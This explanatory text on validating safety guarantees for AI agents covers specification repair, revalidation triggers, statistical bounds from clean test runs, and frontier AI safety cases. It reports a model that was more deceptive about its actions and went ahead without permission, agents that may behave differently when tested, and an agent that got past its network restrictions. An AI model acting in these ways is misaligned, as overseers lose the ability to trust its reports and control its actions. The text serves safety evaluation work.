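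RepairRL achieved this by dropping the requirement to rescue divers at the two greatest depths. At the doubled rate, a full tank lasts 32 steps, while the round trips to those depths take 34 and 46. The success score covers only the oxygen rule, so abandoning these divers doesn't lower it. Georgescu and colleagues do record each change in a readable log, so a person can easily see what the system no longer guarantees.

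The change in the Seaquest test is also less novel than it first seems, because the full specification already had a variable for a faster rate of oxygen loss and a rule that this rate uses two units per step. The repair only deleted the claim that the faster rate can't begin at that oxygen level. If the submarine had started to lose three units per step, the specification would have had no rule for this, and the learning program would have had a harder task. Like other monitors, the environment checker misses anything that the model leaves out.

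Finding a repair may also take too long. A simulation can wait while the programs search for one, but in a real mine the water keeps rising. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the search can become slow for large specifications or frequent repairs, so a real system would need a safe fallback during the search.

### When to validate again

After a repair or a restart, someone has to check whether the remaining evidence still supports the guarantee. This *revalidation* shouldn't wait for an alarm, because some changes make an assumption false without any visible sign. These events should trigger it:

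| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent | Its choices and how well it optimises | Its behaviour on the full range of tasks |
| New tool or part | What it can do and which features it can affect | Its abilities against the model, and every label that relied on an old limit |
| New environment | The starting states, the dynamics and what people mind | All the evidence about the old environment |
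| Repeated alarms, even false ones | The monitor's accuracy, or something the model leaves out | The monitor and the assumption it watches |
| Expiry of an entry in the assumption record | Anything that can change unnoticed, such as the contents of a box | The assumption in that entry |
| Repair of the specification | What the guarantee promises | Whether people still accept it |

OpenAI has some triggers of this kind for its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. According to a news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider updating its reports on these models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or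 new integrations increase the risk.

The modeller can keep the proof, which still holds for the model, but has to work out which evidence connecting the model to reality still applies. If only the robot's software has changed, the first box still contains towels. But the owner's label also depended on a push of half a metre or less, so someone has to check that the new software stays within that limit.

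How much of the earlier validation carries over to a new version of the agent also depends on the kind of guarantee. A shield's proof still holds if the new version has the same actions and sensors. A measured average cost doesn't carry over, because it describes only the policy it was measured on. Evidence that a delicate state is stable may not carry over either if the new agent behaves differently.

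### What 3,000 clean runs show

Test runs without a violation are often the main evidence about an agent. If the chance of a violation is p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 runs, p is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

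| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single violation in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The RepairRL agents' perfect score in the mine comes from ten trained agents, apparently tested for 20 episodes each. Those 200 clean episodes alone support a bound of only 1.5%, so most of the confidence in that result has to come from the theorem.

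A violation rate of 0.1% per task may still be too high. A household robot that does one task a day would have up to a 31% chance of at least one violation in a year. A software agent that does a million tasks a day could cause 1,000 violations daily.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the engineers did 100 runs in each of 30 rooms, and whether the robot breaks something depends entirely on the room. Then they have only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5%. The count is also weak evidence about real use if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The engineers must also count violations without relying on the planner's own labels, or the total will leave out states that the labels missed.

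An upgrade can make the earlier run count unusable because the formula does not account for how the new version's rate relates to the old version's. If the new version has completed 100 clean runs, its bound is 3%. Adding the old version's 3,000 runs lowers the bound to just below 0.1%, but this assumes that the upgrade did not change the rate, which is what the engineers are trying to find out.

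A new version of a model can behave worse than the previous one. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes this account. The new model was more deceptive about its actions, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Clean runs with the earlier model would have been misleading evidence about this one.

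Engineers can sometimes keep some of the old runs in the count. They give the new version the recorded observations from each run and compare its choices with the old version's. If neither version chooses at random and the new one makes the same choice at every step, the run would have gone the same way and still counts. If the choices differ in 200 of the 3,000 recordings, they need to redo only those 200, starting from the point where the versions diverge. This could save a lot of work after a small change to a robot's software, but it won't help much with a language model, which rarely produces exactly the same text after an update.

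### Safety cases that can be reopened

When there are many assumptions, it is hard to see which claims a change affects. A *safety case* organises the assumptions and claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument covers only that context, moving the system to another one requires a new argument.

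In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which link the argument to indicators that can reopen it. For the household robot, the claim that nothing in the first box will break depends on the robot pushing it half a metre at most. An indicator could record the longest push each day. If that push exceeded half a metre, the claim about the box would reopen, as would every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the robot can safely reach the switch.

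Indicators have the same blind spots as other monitors. A developer who chooses both the indicators and their limits could also set the limits too loosely to ever trigger a review. Writing both down at least lets an outsider see what the developer measures and object to a limit.

OpenAI proposed something similar for *frontier* models, the most capable ones, on 28 September 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

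A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. An unanswered priority alert also pauses a run automatically. These two pause rules serve the same purpose as the indicators in a dynamic safety case.

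OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each next stage. This is the company's own account, so it is weak evidence of how strict the reviews are.

thezvi considers the guidelines a good list that would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts that following all of it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks one by one. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. This matters for counts of clean runs, because a run in which the sandbox blocked an escape is evidence that the sandbox works but also evidence against the agent.

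OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, saying that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports a broader objection from David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. He argues that the company relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. Revalidation has the same weakness if an incident triggers it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in September, but the pause came after an agent had got past its network restrictions.

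Such pauses put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors keep going. A News reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.
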